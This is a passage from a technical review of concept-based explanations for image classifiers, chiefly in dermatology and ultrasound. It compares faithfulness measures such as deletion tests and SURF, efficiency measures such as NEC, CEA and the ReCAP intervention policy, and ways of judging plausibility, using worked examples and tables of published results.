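The first difficulty is removing a concept. Some methods paint over its pixels in grey, others fill them in from the surroundings, and others set its score to zero, but none of these is neutral. Kong, Gong and Wang (2024) found in *LCE* that their breast ultrasound classifier gave an all-black image a 96% probability of being benign. Benign tumours look much like black patches on ultrasound, so blacking out a region can add evidence for "benign" instead of removing evidence. When calculating each concept's contribution, they replaced the black with random pixels whose mean and variance matched the dataset.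 This avoids the resemblance to benign tumours, although random noise doesn't look like tissue.

That leads to the second difficulty, which also affects occlusion tests. The output may drop because the edited image looks strange, not because the missing piece mattered. Kumar and Ahuja cite work in which researchers changed a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs to hide its reliance on undesirable features. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) summarises attempts to fix the problem. One retrains the model on the edited images to separate the importance of the missing piece from the strangeness of the image. Another deals with the shape of the deleted region, which can itself reveal the class.

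This second objection is much weaker when the deletion happens just before a linear final layer, because the logit changes predictably even if the features are odd. But the test then has the same weaknesses as zeroing the scores of a strict bottleneck.

Deletion tests can also reward useless explanations. Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, point out that the steepest possible drop comes from treating the whole object as one concept. Kong and colleagues found the same problem with *insertion*, the reverse test, which starts with an empty image and adds the important regions. An earlier method scored highest on a public ultrasound dataset, with 0.87, by showing almost the whole image. They therefore proposed

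Effect Score = (1 − share of image shown) × (Insertion + 1 − Deletion) / 2

The earlier method scores 0.18 on this measure, and the newer one scores 0.56. Judging by these scores, their explanations covered about 73% and 13% of the image, respectively. Without the size penalty, the earlier method would have scored slightly higher, at 0.66 to 0.64. The penalty makes sense if the aim is a readable explanation, but it doesn't make the test a better measure of faithfulness. If a classifier uses the whole image, an explanation that shows the whole image is faithful, even if it isn't very helpful.

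Deletion and insertion tests remain common. Bhusal and colleagues use both to support their claim of faithfulness, as does *ConEx* (2026), a more recent method for finding concepts.

### Surrogate Faithfulness

Kumar and Ahuja's alternative, *Surrogate Faithfulness* (SURF), leaves the image alone and uses the simplest surrogate they could justify. A classifier's final layer usually computes the logit for class i as h · fᵢ plus a constant, where h is the vector of image features and fᵢ the weights for that class. If αᵢ is the length of fᵢ and vᵢ is its direction, then

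logitᵢ = αᵢ × (h · vᵢ)

This already has the form of an importance times a concept score. SURF keeps that form but uses the extracted concepts:

surrogate logitᵢ = Σₖ (importance of concept k for class i) × (score of concept k)

It then adds the classifier's own constant. This requires no training, and the importances now affect the result. SURF reports two errors, both covering every class. One is the average absolute difference between the logits. The other is half the sum of the absolute differences between the class probabilities, which runs from 0 to 1. SURF uses both because logits have no fixed scale, while probabilities mostly reflect the top class.

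A two-class example shows why the other outputs matter. The numbers are invented, and the constants are zero.

| Class | Extracted concepts (score × importance) | Surrogate logit | Classifier logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | Dark patch (1.2 × 1.0), ragged edge (1.0 × 0.8) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Nevus | Even colour (0.4 × 0.5), round outline (0.3 × 1.0) | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The surrogate and the classifier both predict "melanoma", and their melanoma logits are identical. If the mole is a melanoma, this explanation would get a perfect score on ICE's two measures, which compare the models' top class and their logits for the correct class. But the classifier's melanoma probability is 0.62, while the surrogate's is 0.82, so a dermatologist relying on the explanation would mistake a borderline case for a fairly clear one. SURF gives a logit error of 0.5 and a probability error of 0.195.

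Kumar and Ahuja compared the measures on explanations whose faithfulness they knew in advance. They started with the most faithful explanation, which used the final layer's own weights as concepts and importances. They then randomised the importances, and finally the concepts as well. A good measure should show no error for the first explanation and more error after each randomisation. The table gives the probability error under each surrogate.

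| Surrogate | Model's own weights | Random importances | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|
| SURF | 0.000 | 0.862 | 0.883 |
| ICE | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.882 |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |

ICE's surrogate doesn't detect the random importances, and ConceptSHAP's scores best when the explanation is meaningless. SURF passes, but its zero in the first column is guaranteed because the surrogate with those weights is identical to the final layer, so the second column is more informative. With random importances, SURF's surrogate still picked the classifier's top class 97.5% of the time, so label agreement alone would have made a badly wrong explanation look excellent.

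The "perfect" explanation also shows that SURF is a poor measure of how meaningful concepts are. It has one concept per class, so it explains why an image is classified as melanoma only by the presence of features that the model associates with melanoma. Kumar and Ahuja therefore recommend reporting SURF alongside a separate test of whether people can understand the concepts.

### What the benchmark found

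They applied SURF to seven methods, each with five concepts per class, on a network that sorts photographs into 101 classes.

| Method | How it finds concepts | Probability error | Same top class | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | Main directions of variation in the features | 0.932 | 0.2% | 0.002 |
| ConceptSHAP | Directions that preserve accuracy | 0.882 | 6.3% | 0.005 |
| CRAFT | Non-negative parts, split into smaller parts | 0.878 | 90.6% | 0.068 |
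| ICE | Non-negative parts | 0.628 | 98.9% | 0.093 |
| MCD | Groups of directions | 0.426 | 99.4% | 0.145 |
| HU-MCD | Groups of directions, from image segments | 0.384 | 99.7% | 0.149 |
| Sparse autoencoder | A network that rebuilds features from a few active concepts | 0.195 | 99.2% | 0.366 |

Five of the seven surrogates agree with the classifier's label at least nine times in ten, but none reproduces the classifier's full output well. Even the best has the same probability error as the mole example. The last column compares how the surrogate and the classifier rank all the classes, where 1 is a perfect match.

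The sparse autoencoder also had the lowest probability error on two other networks, at 0.226 and 0.567. On a network that estimates age from faces, the autoencoder's surrogate differed from the network by 3.67 years on average, which is quite large given that the network's own average error was 5.14 years. For facial attributes, MCD matched 96.6% of the network's predictions, compared with 81.9% for the autoencoder.

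Kumar and Ahuja suggest two causes. First, most of the methods find a class's concepts using only images of that class. The nevus concepts in the example come from nevi, so they may describe a melanoma poorly and give the wrong nevus logit. Second, most of the methods don't require the concepts to add up to the classifier's logits.

Some of the error may come from the scale of CRAFT's importances. They measure how much of the variation in the output each concept explains, and CRAFT's designers didn't intend users to multiply them by concept scores and add up the results. Importances on the wrong scale would give poor probabilities even if the concepts were good. Scale can't be the whole explanation, because shrinking every logit by the same factor wouldn't change the rank correlation, and CRAFT's rank correlation is only 0.068. But a poor SURF score alone doesn't show whether the concepts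 or the importances are at fault.

Adding more concepts consistently improved only MCD and HU-MCD, before their results levelled off. The autoencoder improved at first and then fluctuated. CDISCO, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and ICE improved slightly or got worse on at least one of the two errors.

### Changing a concept direction

Another approach measures how much the output changes when researchers alter one concept in the features. Li, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, define two such changes for a concept with direction v:

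small addition: h′ = h + εv, where ε is close to zero

removal: h′ = h − [(v · h)/(v · v)] v

The second is the smallest change that brings the concept score to zero. The two can rank concepts differently. In the earlier toy model, blue-whitish veil had a weight of 1.5 and a score of 0.1, and irregular streaks had a weight of 1.0 and a score of 0.7. Adding 0.01 to each score raises the logit by 0.015 for the veil and 0.010 for the streaks, so the veil seems more important. Setting each score to zero lowers the logit by 0.15 for the veil and 0.70 for the streaks, so the streaks seem more important. The addition measures how sensitive the model is to a concept, while the removal measures how much the concept contributed to the logit for this image.

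Removing a concept also affects other concepts whose directions overlap with it. Suppose "fur" has direction (1, 0), "ears" has direction (0.8, 0.6) and the image's features are (1, 1). Removing fur leaves (0, 1), which lowers the ears score from 1.4 to 0.6.

Li and colleagues tested several versions of these measures on language models, not image classifiers. The correlation between versions averaged only about 0.5, so the choice of version could easily change which concepts look faithful. The version that combined the small addition with the change in training loss gave inconsistent results on different subsets of the data. The definition also counts a larger effect on the output as greater faithfulness, so an explanation that correctly lists a concept as unimportant would score badly for that concept.

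*Why Fake?* (2026) tests the concepts together, in networks that detect deepfakes. It replaces one image's concept scores with those of another image and checks whether the prediction now matches the second image's, which it did in 87.34% of cases. Adding or removing concepts also corrected 99.8% of the misclassified examples. These results show that the concepts can control the output, but a large enough change in almost any influential direction could flip a binary decision. The swap is more convincing than the corrections because it uses scores from real images, though if the two images often had the same prediction before the swap, some of the matches would have occurred without it.

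### When the contributions add up

Vielhaben and colleagues designed MCD so that its explanation adds up exactly. MCD splits the features into one part for each concept and a *residual* that no concept covers. Each part's contribution is its product with the class weights w, so that

h · w = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ + r_residual

They call this a *completeness relation*. It holds for almost any set of concepts, because the residual takes up whatever is left, so it doesn't guarantee faithfulness. For example, a logit of 2.0 might split into 0.9 for a dark patch, 0.5 for a ragged edge and 0.6 for the residual. With two random directions in place of those concepts, the split might be 0.1, −0.05 and a residual of 1.95, which is also "complete" but explains almost none of the logit.

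The size of the residual is therefore what matters. Vielhaben and colleagues measure it with a completeness score:

η = 1 − |w_residual|² / |w|²

In their experiments, they used enough concepts to reach η = 0.5. Because the formula squares the lengths, the residual part of the weights is still about 71% as long as the whole at that value. When Kumar and Ahuja tested MCD, they set the residual to zero because users can't interpret it. This is one reason an explanation that adds up exactly can still have a probability error of 0.426.

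*Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025) introduces HU-MCD, which keeps this relation but changes how the concepts are found. HU-MCD uses a general segmentation model to cut images into objects and parts, then groups the segments by their features. It masks the rest of the image inside the network's layers instead of painting over it in a fixed colour.

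The study tested the concepts on 41 people recruited online. Each participant saw an image with one region highlighted and chose which of five groups of example images it belonged to. Participants were right 70.24% of the time with HU-MCD, 42.93% with ACE (an older method that also uses segments) and 31.22% with MCD. Guessing would give about 20%, and the study excluded anyone who scored below that. Participants also found 67% of HU-MCD's concepts recognisable, compared with 46% for ACE and 50% for MCD.

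This is good evidence that HU-MCD's groups make sense to people, but not that they are faithful, because participants never had to work out what the classifier did. To measure faithfulness, Grobrügge and colleagues used deletion and insertion, where HU-MCD did better than both older methods. SURF only partly supports this result. HU-MCD was more faithful than MCD when both had few concepts, but MCD overtook it as the number grew.

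Vielhaben and colleagues had warned that pushing extracted concepts to look interpretable could make a model seem easier to understand than it is. The warning applies to HU-MCD because its segments come from a model trained on outlines that people drew. At five concepts per class, however, HU-MCD showed no sign of being less faithful than MCD, since its probability error was slightly lower.

### Extracted concepts compared with a built-in bottleneck

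Extracting concepts from a trained network can explain the classifier a hospital already uses, without reducing its accuracy or requiring concept annotations. It can also reveal features that nobody thought to list. HU-MCD found a concept for human hands in the "tailed frog" class, presumably because people often hold the frogs in photographs. A bottleneck model built on a list of frog features would have no score for hands, even if hands influenced its other scores.

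A strict concept bottleneck classifies images using only its concept scores, so it has no surrogate error. Clinicians can also correct these scores, and researchers can check them against annotations. But the scores don't explain any other classifier, including a more accurate one trained on the same images.

Kumar and Ahuja write that merging the explanation with the model removes the need for faithfulness checks. That is true of the step from concept scores to label, but the evidence on leakage and grounding shows that the scores still need testing. SURF has a similar limit because it covers only the final layer, not the much longer calculation that produces the features. Building concepts into a model also doesn't ensure that people can understand them. *FaCT* (2025) describes a model that learns its built-in concepts without annotations, and acknowledges that the model's faithful explanations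 may not be interpretable.

Neither kind of explanation is necessarily accurate about the disease. Eshbaugh (2025) found in *Faithful to What?* that simple surrogates could closely match a network's numerical predictions and still predict the real data worse than linear models trained directly on it. A surrogate that reproduces a melanoma classifier's predictions is evidence about the classifier, but testing whether the surrogate's concepts indicate melanoma requires data on patients.

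## What does efficiency mean, and how is it measured?

A faithful explanation can still take too many resources to produce or too long to read. Papers on concept-based classifiers use "efficiency" to mean saving any of at least five different resources.

| Cost | When it arises | Typical measure |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Before training | Diagnostic accuracy with fewer labels |
| Concepts | When someone reads the explanation | Number of concepts in the model, or per class |
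| Corrections or questions | During a diagnosis | Accuracy after each one |
| Computation | When the explanation is generated | Seconds, or runs of the model |
| User's time and effort | During a diagnosis | Time per case, ratings of mental demand |

A saving on one cost often increases another, and some savings make the explanation less faithful.

### Labels

Bie and colleagues measured label efficiency by training MICA's second stage on fewer images. Besides Derm7pt and SkinCon, they used PH2, a set of 200 dermoscopic images that includes 40 melanomas.

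| Dataset | Diagnosis labels | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derm7pt | 34 | 77.9% | 76.9% |
| | 173 | 83.2% | 81.0% |
| | 346 | 84.1% | 82.2% |
| PH2 | 15 | 65.7% | 81.3% |
| | 75 | 96.5% | 93.3% |
| | 150 | 97.7% | 96.0% |
| SkinCon | 225 | 70.1% | 71.5% |
| | 1,126 | 73.5% | 73.2% |
| | 2,252 | 75.9% | 74.3% |

Halving the labels lowered the AUC by between 0.9 and 2.4 points. With only 15 labels on PH2, the AUC fell by 32 points and the accuracy was 81.3%. A model that always predicted "nevus" would be about as accurate, because 80% of the PH2 images are nevi.

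The reduction in labelling is also smaller than it looks, because the encoder still learned from the concept annotations of every training image. Derm7pt has seven annotations for each of 346 training images, or 2,422 in total. Cutting the diagnosis labels from 346 to 34 therefore reduces the combined number of concept and diagnosis labels by only about 11%.

The experiment did not compare the method with another model trained on equally few labels. The closest comparison comes from another test, in which Bie and colleagues removed the training steps that match images with concepts. With all 346 diagnosis labels, this reduced version had an AUC of 71.2% on Derm7pt, less than the full method achieved with 34. The same was true on SkinCon, but not on PH2. Concept annotations can apparently replace many diagnosis labels, as long as a few dozen remain. However, the reduced version seems to have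 used an encoder that never learned from skin images, so an ordinary network trained on the same images would be a stronger baseline.

When Wang and colleagues cut the number of fully annotated images, diagnostic performance fell by 5% to 10% on Derm7pt, SkinCon and LIDC-IDRI, and by more on BrEaST. They conclude that their model is robust with more than about 200 fully annotated images.

This threshold is only a rough guide. The full training set was four-fifths of each dataset, which for BrEaST is about 203 images, so almost any cut takes it below 200. On LIDC-IDRI, performance held up fairly well with 30% of the training data but dropped sharply at 10%, which is about 211 images and still above the threshold.

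Both papers report how well the model diagnoses with fewer labels, but not whether its concept scores remain accurate or how it responds to corrections. The results are therefore evidence about a training method, not about the explanations, which could get worse while the diagnoses stay good.

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) trained simple classifiers on the features of a standard network and found that concepts were often harder to learn than the classes they were supposed to explain. For example, "toilet", "shower" and "bathtub" were harder to learn than "bathroom". They didn't vary the number of labels, but a model with few labels might well learn the class before the concepts.

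Developers can avoid human concept annotation by using other AI models. In *VLG-CBM*, Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024) had a language model list visual features for each class and an object detector look for them in the training images. But as in Shi and colleagues' training data, the detector searched only for features listed for the image's true class, so the labels also train the concept predictor to recognise the class.

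### Concepts shown

Ramaswamy and colleagues describe an explanation that lists 37 concepts for the prediction "bedroom", from "bed" (+4.2) to "flower" (−0.1). To find out how many concepts people can handle, they studied 125 online crowdworkers. Participants recognised 71.7% of the concepts per image when the explanation used 8 concepts, but 56.8% when it used 32. Most participants wanted no more than 32 concepts.

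The limit of 32 is a stated preference, and people were already missing many concepts at that length. The limit may also differ for specialists. A dermatologist who uses the seven-point checklist every day could probably read its seven concepts faster than a crowdworker could read seven unfamiliar ones.

#### The number of effective concepts

Srivastava and colleagues measure the length of an explanation by the *number of effective concepts* (NEC):

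NEC = (1/C) × Σᵢ Σⱼ 1{Wᵢⱼ ≠ 0}

Here C is the number of classes, and Wᵢⱼ is the weight of concept j for class i. The expression in braces is 1 if the weight is not zero and 0 otherwise. NEC is therefore the average number of concepts that the label head uses per class. With two classes, if the head uses seven concepts for melanoma and three for nevus, NEC is 5.

They recommend comparing models at an NEC of 5, partly because people can check five concepts easily and partly because random concepts do well when a model can use many of them. To reach this number, they train the label head with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, then delete the smallest remaining weights if necessary. The table gives label accuracy at an NEC of 5.

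| Images and frozen network | Random concepts | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.0% | 52.9% | 59.7% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 41.5% | 60.3% | 73.2% |
| CUB, CLIP | 25.4% | 31.4% | 60.4% |
| CUB, ResNet-18 | 68.9% | 53.5% | 75.8% |

In three of the four settings, the limit separates real concepts from random ones. But in the last row, random concepts score 15 points higher than the label-free CBM and come within 7 points of VLG-CBM. NEC limits how many concepts each class uses, but not the size of the pool they come from. Here the five concepts for each class could come from any of 512 random scores, which may be enough if the network's features already separate the species well. A low NEC therefore doesn't rule out meaningless concepts, and papers that use it still need the random baseline.

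If a model uses all its concepts but shows the user only the top five, the explanation can leave out concepts that affect the prediction. Srivastava and colleagues tested this on bird images by deleting all but the five largest weights for each class. This changed 49% of the label-free CBM's predictions, 81% of LaBo's and 98% of LM4CV's. It changed only 0.12% of VLG-CBM's predictions, because that model already used about five concepts per class.

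The large changes in the other three models suggest that a short list can leave out much of what decided the label. However, the test ranks concepts by weight, while a list for one image would normally rank them by contribution, so the test doesn't quite match what a user would see. For example, in the toy mole model, blue-whitish veil has the second-largest weight but makes the smallest contribution.

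Training the model to use few concepts avoids this loss of faithfulness but can reduce accuracy. With CLIP features, VLG-CBM's accuracy on birds was 60.4% at an NEC of 5 and averaged 66.0% over six NEC limits from 5 to 30.

#### Concept-efficient accuracy

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Shared Concept Bottleneck Models*, object that NEC requires changes to how a model is trained. They propose a score that anyone can calculate afterwards, *concept-efficient accuracy* (CEA):

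CEA = accuracy / (logₖ m)^β

Here m is the number of concepts in the model. The base k is the smallest number of yes-or-no answers that could distinguish all the classes, which is log₂ of the number of classes, rounded up. The exponent β sets the penalty for extra concepts, and Zhao and colleagues use β = 0.25.

Two models, DN-CBM and LM4CV, show how the score works on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Three yes-or-no answers can distinguish only 8 classes and four can distinguish up to 16, so k is 4 for this dataset. DN-CBM discovers its concepts automatically and names them afterwards, while LM4CV searches for a small set of useful descriptions. The number of concepts for LM4CV is inferred from its published score.

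| Model | Concepts (m) | Accuracy | log₄ m | (log₄ m)^0.25 | CEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DN-CBM | 8,192 | 88.2% | 6.50 | 1.60 | 55.2% |
| LM4CV | 50 | 81.4% | 2.82 | 1.30 | 62.8% |

LM4CV gets the higher score even though it makes many more mistakes. DN-CBM would score higher if β were below about 0.1, and the theory does not determine the right value of β.

The theoretical minimum is also questionable. It assumes that each concept is either present or absent, but the label heads in these models receive graded scores, which can carry much more information. And a model could reach the minimum of four concepts by giving each class an arbitrary four-digit binary code, which would explain nothing.

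Zhao and colleagues' own model, PS-CBM, merges concepts that respond to nearly the same images and shares them between classes. Over 11 datasets, it averaged 78.3% accuracy with 545 concepts, while VLG-CBM averaged 75.2% with 732. Its CEA was 59.0%, compared with 57.0% for VLG-CBM. Using fewer concepts without losing accuracy is an improvement, but 545 is the size of the whole vocabulary, not the number of concepts a user reads for one image.

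Neither measure considers what the concepts mean. In Zhao and colleagues' examples, one compact explanation for a bird photograph includes "distinctive song".

### Corrections and questions

When a clinician can correct the model, efficiency can mean how much the diagnosis improves with each correction. In Koh and colleagues' knee x-ray experiment, two of ten possible corrections removed about a quarter of the error. The improvement depends on which concepts the clinician checks first, so researchers have developed *intervention policies* to choose the order.

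*ReCAP* (Nahiduzzaman, Bab-Hadiashar and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier policy based on the model's uncertainty about a concept, the expected improvement in the prediction from correcting it, and the cost of asking about it. The toy mole model shows why the order in which concepts are checked matters. Suppose its scores of 0.8 for atypical network, 0.1 for veil and 0.7 for streaks are the probabilities that each concept is present.

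| Concept checked | Label if present | Label if absent | Chance that the label changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atypical network | Melanoma | Nevus | 20% |
| Blue-whitish veil | Melanoma | Melanoma | 0% |
| Irregular streaks | Melanoma | Nevus | 30% |

A policy that picked the largest weight would check the network first, but checking the streaks is more likely to change the label. Checking only the veil can't change it. Stopping early is risky because correcting only one of two errors that cancel out can make a correct diagnosis wrong, as Verghese and colleagues showed in their work on partial corrections.

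#### Asking the model instead of the clinician

ReCAP uses the same idea without human corrections. It queries the model's own concept predictor one question at a time, stops when confidence in the diagnosis is high enough, and presents the answers as the explanation. For each question, the predictor returns "present" or "absent", or abstains if its uncertainty is too high.

At each step, ReCAP picks the concept with the lowest value of

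Σₐ p(a)³ × G(a)

Here p(a) is the probability that the predictor gives answer a, and G(a) measures how uncertain the diagnosis would still be after that answer. G(a) is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities of the diagnoses, so it is 0 when the diagnosis is certain and 0.5 when two diagnoses are equally likely.

Suppose half of all moles are melanomas, and a mole is a melanoma exactly when it has one of two common findings but not both. Each of these findings is present in half of the moles, but knowing only one of them doesn't help predict the diagnosis. A third, rarer finding is present in 10% of moles, all of which are melanomas.

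- Asking about either common finding leaves the diagnosis at 50–50 whatever the answer, so the value is 2 × 0.5³ × 0.5 = 0.125.
- Asking about the rare finding settles the diagnosis if it is present. If it is absent, 44% of the remaining moles are melanomas and G is 0.494, so the value is 0.9³ × 0.494 = 0.36.

ReCAP therefore checks one common finding first and then the other, which settles every case. A method that always checked the most informative finding next would start with the rare one, which leaves 90% of the moles undecided.

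Nahiduzzaman and colleagues found this pattern in a simulation that included such a pair. ReCAP was 51% accurate after one question, compared with 62% for a method based on information gain, but it reached 80% after two. The other method stayed between 70% and 81% for two to seven questions. ReCAP was the less accurate method when the two findings had little or no combined effect, because the rule still favoured questions that split the cases evenly.

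#### Whether the answers are correct

Because a short explanation isn't much use if its concepts are wrong, Nahiduzzaman and colleagues also measure the *reliable concept acquisition rate*, the share of explanations that contain no incorrectly predicted concept. The table gives averages over five medical datasets, covering retinal photographs, breast ultrasound, skin lesions, knee x-rays and blood cells. Generative IP and V-IP are earlier methods that also choose concepts one at a time.

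| Method | Concepts used | Diagnostic accuracy | No wrong concept, all cases | No wrong concept, correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCAP | 2.0 | 85.8% | 84.7% | 90.4% |
| Generative IP | 4.7 | 83.8% | 65.4% | 72.9% |
| V-IP | 7.2 | 82.8% | 50.0% | 58.9% |
| Standard CBM | 11.6 | 84.5% | 50.0% | 53.6% |

With Generative IP, 27% of the correct diagnoses came with at least one wrong concept. ReCAP reduced this to just under 10% while using fewer than half as many concepts.

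Some of this gain comes from making the list shorter. If each concept were independently right 95% of the time, a list of two would be entirely right in 90% of cases and a list of five in 77%. In the simulation, where the predictor had the same error rate for every concept, all the methods were about equally reliable at the same list length. But length can't explain all of the gain. On blood cells, ReCAP's rate stayed above 90% for lists of two to ten concepts, while the other methods' rates generally fell. The standard CBM's figures also count only a few of its highest-weight concepts, to match the length of ReCAP's lists.

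The measure needs to be read together with accuracy, because an empty explanation contains no wrong concepts. It compares the concepts with human annotations, so it tests whether the stated evidence is true, not whether the explanation is faithful.

ReCAP's last step shows how efficiency and faithfulness can conflict. It deletes a concept from the finished list if the diagnosis stays the same without it and the probabilities barely change. On knee x-rays, this cut the average list from 5.4 concepts to 2.9 and raised the share of lists with no wrong concept from 88.3% to 90.4%. But the deleted answers, some of which were wrong, had helped determine which questions came next. The shorter list is therefore enough to support the diagnosis, but it is no longer a complete record of how the model reached it.

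The shorter list gives the reader less to read but takes more computing time to produce, because ReCAP estimates the predictor's uncertainty by running it repeatedly with random parts switched off.

### Computing time

Explaining a prediction from a concept bottleneck with a linear label head takes almost no extra computation, because the model already calculates each concept's contribution. Explaining an ordinary network can take far more.

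In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) look for the smallest sets of concepts that are enough to keep a prediction, and the smallest sets whose removal changes it. They erase concepts from the network's internal features and check the output. A vocabulary of 300 concepts has 2³⁰⁰ possible sets, and confirming that one set is enough also means trying every combination of the other concepts.

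They avoid most of this work by assuming that restoring an erased concept never turns the model away from its original prediction. They can then check a set with a single run of the network's final part, by erasing everything else at once. They report evidence that supports this assumption, but it can fail when some concepts count against the prediction. Suppose a melanoma logit has these parts:

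atypical network (+1.5) + streaks (+0.5) + even colour (−0.8) − 1.0 = 0.2

The model outputs "melanoma". With only the network concept left, the logit is 0.5, so the quick check accepts that concept as sufficient. But when the even colour is also kept, the logit is −0.3 and the label is "nevus", so the full check would have rejected the explanation.

Another shortcut is to check only sets of one or two concepts. For a vocabulary of 300, that is at most 45,150 sets, but the search misses any explanation that needs three or more concepts. Canizales and colleagues found that this simple search was consistently fast. A more sophisticated search was faster with two ways of erasing concepts, but by far the slowest with a third, which requires a lot of computation for every combination. Even with ten hours per run, some pairings of search and erasure method found no sufficient sets.

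Finding more explanations can also create work for the user. For a network that confused lakes with pasture in satellite images, one configuration found an average of more than 10,000 sufficient sets per image. Canizales and colleagues therefore look for sets that apply to many images. In each of the four cases they examined most closely, at least one erasure method covered every image with five or fewer explanations. A list that short is easy to read, but it describes how the model treats a group of images and leaves out other explanations for each image.

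### The user's time and effort

Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, directly measured the demands that explanations place on users, though the explanations were not concept-based. They asked 28 healthcare professionals in the United States, most of them radiologists, to diagnose breast ultrasound images. Participants first worked alone, then with an AI system that gave only a diagnosis. The system next added probabilities, then the location of the suspected tumour, and finally areas of high and low confidence within that location. Participants saw ten images at each step and then rated their mental demand and stress on five-point scales.

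None of the additions significantly changed mental demand compared with seeing only the diagnosis. Stress rose by about 0.4 points when the system added the tumour's location, but this was the only significant result among six comparisons, so it may be due to chance. Everyone went through the steps in the same order, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the explanations from practice or fatigue.

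Participants took longer over images when the AI's confidence was below 90%. Rezaeian and colleagues suggest that the AI's low confidence made them more cautious, but these images may also have been harder for people to diagnose. Either way, extra time on a doubtful case may be worthwhile, so a faster diagnosis is more efficient only if it is at least as accurate.

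## How do annotators and clinicians judge plausibility?

A short explanation saves a clinician time only if the clinician finds it believable. Many papers claim that their explanations are plausible but report no human evaluation. The evidence for plausibility ranges from a single example figure to judgements from more than a hundred clinicians.

### Examples chosen by the researchers

Dong and colleagues illustrate their model's plausibility with example explanations for skin lesions, which include heatmaps and confidence scores for concepts such as streaks and blue-whitish veil. Bie and colleagues also rely on examples to show that MICA is plausible, as do Wang and colleagues for their Concept Complement Bottleneck Model, but no clinician rated the explanations in either paper.

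Researchers choose which explanations to print as examples, so the examples don't show how often explanations look that good. Dong and colleagues' test set has about 124 images. Even if a dermatologist found four out of five explanations absurd, the researchers would still have about 25 sensible ones to choose from.

### Agreement with annotations

A more systematic method is to have annotators record which concepts they see in an image, without showing them the model's explanation, and then measure how often the explanation agrees with their annotations. Concept accuracy is the simplest such measure, and ReCAP's rate of explanations with no wrong concept is another. Nahiduzzaman and colleagues name validation with clinicians as a next step.

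Concept accuracy weights every concept equally, even those that did not affect the predicted label. Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, propose three measures that account for each concept's importance. They tested the measures on a post-hoc CBM that classifies birds, using CUB's 112 concepts and its rather noisy labels.

The *concept existence metric* checks whether the most important concepts are really in the image:

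existence = (number of the top l concepts that the annotations mark as present) / l

A concept's importance here is its score multiplied by its weight for the predicted class. The table shows the metric applied to one of the paper's examples, a photograph of an American redstart.

| Rank | Concept | Present in annotations? | Existence metric up to this rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White throat | No | 0.00 |
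| 2 | White back | No | 0.00 |
| 3 | Plain head | Yes | 0.33 |
| 4 | Black throat | Yes | 0.50 |
| 5 | Mainly white | No | 0.40 |

A birdwatcher would reject this explanation because it gives the bird both a white throat and a black one. Across the test set, the top concept was present 49.3% of the time, and the top five concepts 41.2%. For correctly classified images, the figures were only slightly higher, at 55.4% and 45.8%.

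However, when Aysel and colleagues ranked concepts by score alone, the top concept was present 84.3% of the time. One possible reason for the gap is that a concept can be important because it is absent. Scores and weights in a post-hoc CBM can both be negative. If "white throat" has a score of −2 and a weight of −1.5 for redstarts, it adds 3 to the redstart logit. The model has correctly used the lack of a white throat, but the metric counts this as an error. "No white throat" would be a plausible reason, so part of the problem may be how the explanation is displayed.

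The *concept location metric* checks whether the most active region of a concept's map contains the annotated centre of the matching body part. Aysel and colleagues could match 89 of the 112 concepts to a body part. The last column of the table below shows how often a randomly placed region of the same size would contain the centre.

| Size of region | Top concept's region contains the centre | Random region |
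|---|---|---|
| 1/12 of the image | 13.3% | 8.3% |
| 1/4 of the image | 33.4% | 25.0% |
| 1/2 of the image | 59.0% | 50.0% |

The maps do only slightly better than chance. A map that always marked the middle of the picture might do as well, because photographers tend to put the bird near the middle.

The *concept global importance metric* compares the label head's weights with the annotations. For concept j, it is the cosine similarity

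(θⱼ · Vⱼ) / (|θⱼ| |Vⱼ|)

where θⱼ lists the concept's weight for every class and Vⱼ lists its annotated value for every class. The result runs from −1 to 1. (Two other versions replace the weights with average concept scores, or with weights multiplied by average scores.) Many concepts scored near or below zero, and "black eye colour" scored −0.63. Aysel and colleagues take such values as a reason to doubt the explanations.

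This measure is flawed because it can change while the model's predictions stay the same. Suppose the annotations for three species are (1, 1, 0) and the weights are (−1, −1, −2). The similarity is −0.58. Adding 2 to every weight gives (1, 1, 0) and a similarity of 1, but it raises the logits of all three species by the same amount, so their probabilities don't change. A negative similarity means that the weights would look odd to a user, but it doesn't show that the model uses the concept wrongly.

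Aysel and colleagues describe their metrics as sanity checks, not as measures of how useful the explanations are. An explanation can match the annotations without being plausible. For example, an annotator can confirm that a mole contains brown pigment without agreeing that brown pigment is a reason to diagnose melanoma.

### A language model as the judge

Canizales and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to judge the relevance of concepts. For each group of images, they gave it the true class, the predicted class and a list of concept names, and prompted it to sort the names into relevant and irrelevant. They then applied these labels to the concept sets that their search had found to be enough to keep or change a prediction.

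Each concept in these sets has a sign, which shows whether the image's features point towards the concept or away from it. An explanation is *fully plausible* when every positive concept in it is relevant and every negative one is irrelevant. It is *fully implausible* when no concept fits this rule, and *partially plausible* when only some do. The *validity ratio* is the share of concepts that fit the rule. One explanation for images of ships consisted of four positive concepts, "boat", "sausage", "wreck" and "sea". If Gemini classed everything except "sausage" as relevant, the ratio would be 0.75.

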